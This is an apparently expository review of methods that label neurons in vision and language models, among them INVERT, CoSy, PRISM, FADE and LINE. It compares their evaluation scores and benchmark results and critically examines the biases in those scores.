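The shortcut can miss the best combination of concepts, because that combination may include a concept that scores poorly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best combination for a related family of methods. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the earlier labels from beam search were not the best. They measured the overlap between a neuron's active region and the concept's location in the image, whereas INVERT uses the AUC, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. But INVERT's concepts overlap too, since every husky is also a dog, and nobody has measured how often its search misses the best combination.

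INVERT also tests whether a label could fit a neuron by chance. The AUC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two groups of numbers come from the same distribution. Here the groups are the neuron's activations on images with and without the concept. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, meaning a difference of that size would often arise by chance, while INVERT's own labels all had p-values below 0.005.

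A low p-value on this test is only weak evidence for a label, because the test assumes the label was chosen in advance, while INVERT picks the best of thousands. Even if a neuron had nothing to do with any of the 1,473 concepts, we would expect about 74 of them to pass at the usual 5% level and about seven at 0.5%. A high p-value is still a good reason to reject a label.

### How often are the labels right?

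Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, where the right label is known. They compared it with Network Dissection, a method from 2017 that looks at where in an image a neuron is active. Network Dissection marks the regions with the highest activations, scales them up to the size of the image, and compares them with a mask that outlines the concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

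IoU = area where both apply ÷ area where at least one applies

| Network | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (classifier) | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet (classifier) | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 (classifier) | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| Mask R-CNN (segmentation) | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN (segmentation) | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The gap for the three classifiers is huge, but the comparison is unfair to Network Dissection. ImageNet has no object outlines, so the researchers made masks from bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around objects and include a lot of background. A classifier's output neuron also returns a single number rather than a grid, so it has no active region to compare with a mask. The last two networks mark objects pixel by pixel, which suits Network Dissection, and on those the two methods performed almost equally. It is fair to conclude that INVERT works where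 Network Dissection doesn't apply well, using ordinary image labels, which are much cheaper to collect than outlines.

There is some indirect evidence that labels for neurons inside a network carry over to new pictures. Bykov and colleagues chose 46 categories from another image collection, Caltech101, that have close equivalents in ImageNet. For each category, they took the inner neuron with the highest AUC for the ImageNet equivalent and used it as a detector, without any training on the new images. Depending on the network, this sorted 40% to 63% of the pictures correctly, well above the roughly 2% expected from guessing but far below the more than 90% achieved by a properly trained final layer.

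### "African chameleon" becomes "Chinese text"

When Bykov and colleagues applied INVERT to neuron 154 with the ordinary ImageNet labels, the best single concept was "African chameleon". The label passed the significance test, but it was only the closest match on a list that had no entry for watermarks.

They then added 100 images to the dataset, 50 with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and ran INVERT again. This time it labelled the neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. INVERT can confirm that a network detects an unwanted feature and identify the neuron responsible, but only if someone already suspects the feature and supplies images of it. DORA can reveal which features to suspect, so the two methods are more useful together than either is alone.

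With labels for the whole layer, the researchers could also trace how the watermark affects the network's answers. Each neuron in this layer connects to the outputs through simple weights, and a larger weight means a stronger influence. Of the three neurons with the most influence on the "carton" output, one detects boxes and another is neuron 154. For a photograph of a carton with a watermark, the researchers split the "carton" heatmap into these neurons' contributions. The box detector marked the box and neuron 154 marked only the watermark, so both a relevant feature and a spurious one contributed to the network's answer for this picture.

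### Does the AUC flatter rare concepts?

The earlier caution about rare concepts applies to the 0.99 for "Chinese text". Only 50 of the 50,100 images in the enlarged dataset had an added Chinese watermark, so even at 0.99, about 500 of the other images outrank a watermarked one on average. Someone who looked through the neuron's strongest activations might find mostly images without the concept.

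The AUC of 0.99 doesn't prove that this is the case here. It would also be 0.99 if 49 of the 50 watermarked images ranked above everything else and the last one landed in the middle. Some of the 500 may even be correct detections, since ImageNet has watermarks of its own. The lab had to remove two of 1,000 sample photographs from its DORA experiment for this reason, and at the same rate the validation set would contain about 100 such pictures. The earlier AUC of 0.94 doesn't have this problem, because half the images in that test had watermarks. Neuron 154 very probably detects Chinese characters, but the 0.99 is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

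Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) raise a more serious objection to INVERT in general. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, they tested 18 ways of scoring a label, including INVERT's AUC. In one test, they deleted half of a concept's labels at random, so that, for example, only half of all huskies were still labelled "husky". A good score should drop, because the label has become too narrow. INVERT's AUC dropped noticeably for only 53% of neurons, far below the 90% that Oikarinen and colleagues required.

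This again happens because the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron ranks all 50 husky images above the other 49,950. If 25 of them lose their label, they count as negatives along with the other 49,950. On average, about 12 of them rank above each remaining husky image, so the AUC falls by 0.00025, too little to notice. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on this score alone, since it favours labels that are too specific. IoU, the score behind Network Dissection, passed both of their tests.

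Bykov and colleagues had noticed part of the problem themselves. With no restrictions, INVERT tends to choose single classes, which make up only 0.1% of the images each. They therefore let users set a minimum concept size, so that a label must apply to at least, say, 0.5% of the dataset. This produces broader labels at a lower AUC. For neuron 88 in ResNet18, the results were:

| Minimum size | Label | Share of images | AUC |
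|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the three settings | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.5% | recreational vehicle OR truck, AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 1% | public transport OR motor vehicle, AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

We cannot tell from the AUC which of these descriptions is best. The third label has the lowest score, perhaps because it is too broad or because the first is too narrow, and the user has to choose a minimum size without knowing which.

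The remedy also makes faults harder to find. "Chinese text" applied to 0.1% of the enlarged dataset, so a minimum of 0.2% would have ruled it out as a label on its own. This is easy to work around for watermarks, since a program can add them to as many photographs as needed, but much harder for rare flaws that can't be added so easily, such as an unusual medical device in a handful of X-rays.

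## Testing written descriptions of neurons, from 2024

By 2024, INVERT was one of several programs that described neurons in words, and some of the others were not tied to the labels of a dataset. The lab compared it with three of them:

- MILAN (2022) writes captions. Its developers trained it on human descriptions of image regions. It captions the regions that activate a neuron most, and prefers captions that people would rarely use for other neurons.
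- FALCON (2023) crops a neuron's strongest images to the important region and uses CLIP to find matching captions in a collection of 400 million. It then removes concepts that also fit the neuron's weakest images.
- CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to pick the concept that best matches the neuron's strongest images from a long list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.

Each method came with its own test, so nobody could say which was best. The developers of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect checked their labels on output neurons. FALCON's developers asked paid online workers to choose the best description for a set of images, and MILAN's developers compared its captions with human ones. In the CoSy paper, Kopf and colleagues object that such human studies judge a description mainly by the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

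### How CoSy scores a description

CoSy (short for Concept Synthesis) is based on a simple idea. If a neuron detects coffee mugs, pictures of coffee mugs should activate it, and a text-to-image model can produce such pictures from almost any description. The test has three steps:

1. Generate 50 images from the description with Stable Diffusion XL, a freely available text-to-image model. For networks trained on ImageNet, the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the description.
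2. Run the network on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, such as the ImageNet validation images, and record the neuron's activations. If the neuron returns a grid of numbers, take the average.
3. Compare the activations on the generated images with those on the control images.

CoSy makes this comparison with two scores. One is the AUC, here the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a control image. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

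MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images

Suppose a neuron's mean activation is 1 on the control images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3 on the generated images. The MAD is then (3 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 4. Unlike the AUC, the MAD reflects the size of the difference, but a few extreme values can distort it.

The test works only if networks respond to generated images much as they do to real photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this by comparing the two for the same classes on four ImageNet classifiers. The generated images activated the matching output neurons slightly more, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily.

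They then scored 50 output neurons in each classifier, once with the true class name and once with a random one. The average AUCs were 0.98 to 0.99 for true names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. The MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for true names and close to 0 for random ones. CoSy can clearly separate a correct description from an unrelated one, but that is an easy task. A user is more likely to need help choosing between similar descriptions, such as "husky" and "dog".

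### Which method describes neurons best?

For the main comparison, Kopf and colleagues randomly chose 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC, with the MAD in brackets.

| Network (training images) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
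| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

MILAN did little better than chance, and on one network it did slightly worse than chance. The gap between MILAN and the other two methods is too large to be due to which neurons the researchers happened to sample.

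The comparison between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect is much less clear. INVERT had the highest AUC on four networks and tied on a fifth, but it chooses its labels to maximise the AUC, and Kopf and colleagues concede that this may favour it. On the MAD, which neither method maximises, CLIP-Dissect did better on five of the six networks. Most of the differences are also small. Three of the paper's authors, Kopf, Bykov and Höhne, had also developed INVERT, which is another reason to give little weight to its narrow lead in AUC.

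INVERT's worst result was on DINO, a network trained on images without labels. DINO may have features that ImageNet's class names don't cover, in which case CLIP-Dissect's longer word list would be an advantage. The researchers also restricted INVERT to single labels, so the benchmark doesn't test combinations such as "dog OR llama".

In ResNet18, descriptions from all the methods tended to score lower in earlier layers, although the drop was smaller for the AUC than for the MAD. FALCON, which the researchers added for this experiment, stayed near an AUC of 0.5, as did MILAN. FALCON normally describes only neurons that pass its thresholds, and just 27 did across the three layers where it worked. Kopf and colleagues switched the thresholds off to get 50 neurons per layer, which may have lowered FALCON's scores, but it also trailed INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on the 27 neurons that passed.

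A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the image generator can't draw it. MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think this contributed to its low scores. They argue that people should be able to understand a description, so one that is hard to picture is poor anyway.

This is a good answer for "similar patterns" but not for "white areas", which anyone can picture. Some neurons do detect such simple features, like the CLIP neuron for white backgrounds that DORA flagged. The problem is probably worst in the early layers, where neurons respond to edges and colours, so CoSy may understate how well a method describes those neurons.

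### PRISM gives a neuron several descriptions

CoSy scores one description at a time, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and any single description of it will be incomplete or vague. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, address this for language models. There the input is a text, and a neuron has an activation for each token (a word or part of a word). PRISM works as follows:

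1. Run a large collection of web texts through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens. Average the neuron's activation over each excerpt and select 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1%.
2. Convert each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. From each cluster, take the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and mark the tokens that activated the neuron most. Ask another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for a short description of what they have in common.

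One example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019. OpenAI had listed it as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions of it include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns".

These may be related. "A week" and "one week" mean nearly the same thing, and personal stories often contain both. PRISM sorts whole excerpts by meaning, so a neuron that responds to one common type of word could receive different descriptions for recipes, diaries and news reports.

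PRISM has two scores. To measure polysemanticity, it converts the five descriptions into vectors and averages the similarity between every pair. A neuron with one concept should get five similar descriptions, so low similarity suggests polysemanticity. To measure accuracy, PRISM adapts CoSy to text. Gemini writes ten texts for each description, and PRISM compares the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts.

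As a first check on the polysemanticity score, one co-author described the clusters for six features without seeing PRISM's descriptions and rated how much the clusters had in common. The ratings agreed closely with the automatic score, but the test was very small, with only one rater and six features.

### Does PRISM beat a single description?

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues tested neurons in two language models and *sparse autoencoder* features in two others. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that breaks a layer's activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. The table shows average AUCs for about 60 neurons or features per model. The rival method was OpenAI's GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other three models.

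| Model | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Rival's single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (neurons) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (neurons) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small (autoencoder features) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope (autoencoder features) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The paper's claim that PRISM is more accurate is based on the best-of-five column. This column gives PRISM five attempts per neuron and its rival one, and counts only the attempt that scores highest on the test itself. Another experiment in the paper indicates how much that helps. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the average AUC was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of five still reached 0.65, as high as the score for GPT-Explain's real descriptions.

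PRISM's descriptions contain real information, since 0.85 is well above the 0.65 for shuffled ones. But a typical PRISM description is about as accurate as one from GPT-Explain. If a neuron responded to all five concepts, all five descriptions should score well, and the low average suggests that many don't. Finding out whether PRISM is better would require giving GPT-Explain five attempts too.

The low averages also make the polysemanticity score harder to interpret. In Llama, the five descriptions of a neuron were often almost as dissimilar as random ones. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama's features have more diverse descriptions. But with an average AUC of 0.52, many of these descriptions may be wrong, and wrong descriptions would also differ from one another.

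### Generated texts and natural texts give different answers

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed a broader test for language models. They are not complete outsiders, since some of them work at TU Berlin and BIFOLD and one, Sebastian Lapuschkin, is also an author of CoSy. FADE has four scores:

- *Clarity* measures whether texts generated from the description activate the feature more than natural texts do. It is CoSy's AUC on another scale, |2 × AUC − 1|, so an AUC of 0.85 becomes 0.70.
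- *Responsiveness* makes the same comparison using only natural texts, which a language model has rated for whether they contain the concept.
- *Purity* measures whether the feature's strongest activations come only from texts with the concept.
- *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts generated from that description are about belts and don't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated the feature contained the word. A test based only on generated texts would score this partly correct description much like a completely wrong one.

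One of PRISM's conclusions is that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than autoencoder features. Puri and colleagues found mixed results when they compared the two in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Neurons had higher average clarity (0.67 against 0.57), but autoencoder features had higher responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61). Autoencoder features often respond to something very specific, which makes it hard to write a description precise enough to generate the right texts. PRISM's test uses only generated texts, so its low scores for these features may partly reflect imprecise descriptions.

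The neurons' average faithfulness was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A description can therefore accurately predict what activates a neuron without describing the neuron's effect on the model's output, which CoSy doesn't test.

### Too specific, and too dependent on the generator

Both of CoSy's scores fail the sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. The AUC uses the same formula as INVERT's, so it has the same bias towards labels that are too specific. The MAD drops noticeably for only 60% of neurons when half of a concept's labels are missing.

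The bias is hard to avoid in CoSy. The test counts only the generated images as examples of the concept, although some control images may show it too. It therefore needs a score that missing labels barely affect, and such a score can't penalise a description for being too narrow.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs, and a tenth of the control images show dogs. Generated images of huskies would outrank the 90% of control images without dogs and, on average, half of those with dogs, for an AUC of 0.95. Generated images of dogs of all breeds would also get 0.95, so "husky" and "dog" would have the same CoSy score, even though only "dog" is right.

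Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score separates right from wrong labels for neurons whose function is known. The correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for its MAD. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated inputs with a second test on real data, or having another model check every image for the concept.

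Some later work has moved in this direction. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which introduces a new labelling method, uses generated images and the AUC but adds a score based on real images. The score uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how strongly each photograph shows the concept.

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) reran CoSy with 100 neurons per network and could not reproduce INVERT's lead. On the four networks that both papers tested, INVERT's AUC was 0.08 to 0.10 lower than in the original benchmark. Across all six networks in *LINE*, INVERT averaged 0.82 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. Some change is normal because the two papers sampled different neurons, but the ranking of the two methods is evidently fragile.

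Zaigrajew and colleagues' own method, LINE, averaged 0.95. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes images of it, and the language model uses the neuron's average activation to decide whether its next proposal should go in the same direction. LINE searches for descriptions in much the same way as CoSy tests them, and it normally uses the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The two versions did equally well on a test without generated images, so part of LINE's CoSy score came from sharing a generator with the test.

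That other test correlates a neuron's activations with SigLIP's estimates, and it changed the ranking. Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation on both networks trained on photographs of places, although LINE and CLIP-Dissect had beaten it on AUC. The correlations were very small, averaging about 0.05 even for LINE. SigLIP's errors may partly explain this, but a label can evidently have an AUC near 1 and still predict little about how a neuron responds across a whole dataset.

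Human raters can replace SigLIP, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a full study with paid raters would cost $108,000. They reduced this to $720 by showing raters mainly the most informative images and correcting for the raters' mistakes, which affected about 13% of answers. In their study, Linear Explanations produced the best descriptions of vision neurons. This method gives a neuron several weighted concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Two of the researchers had developed it in a 2024 paper that also used correlation as a score, so its win calls for the same caution as INVERT's lead on AUC.
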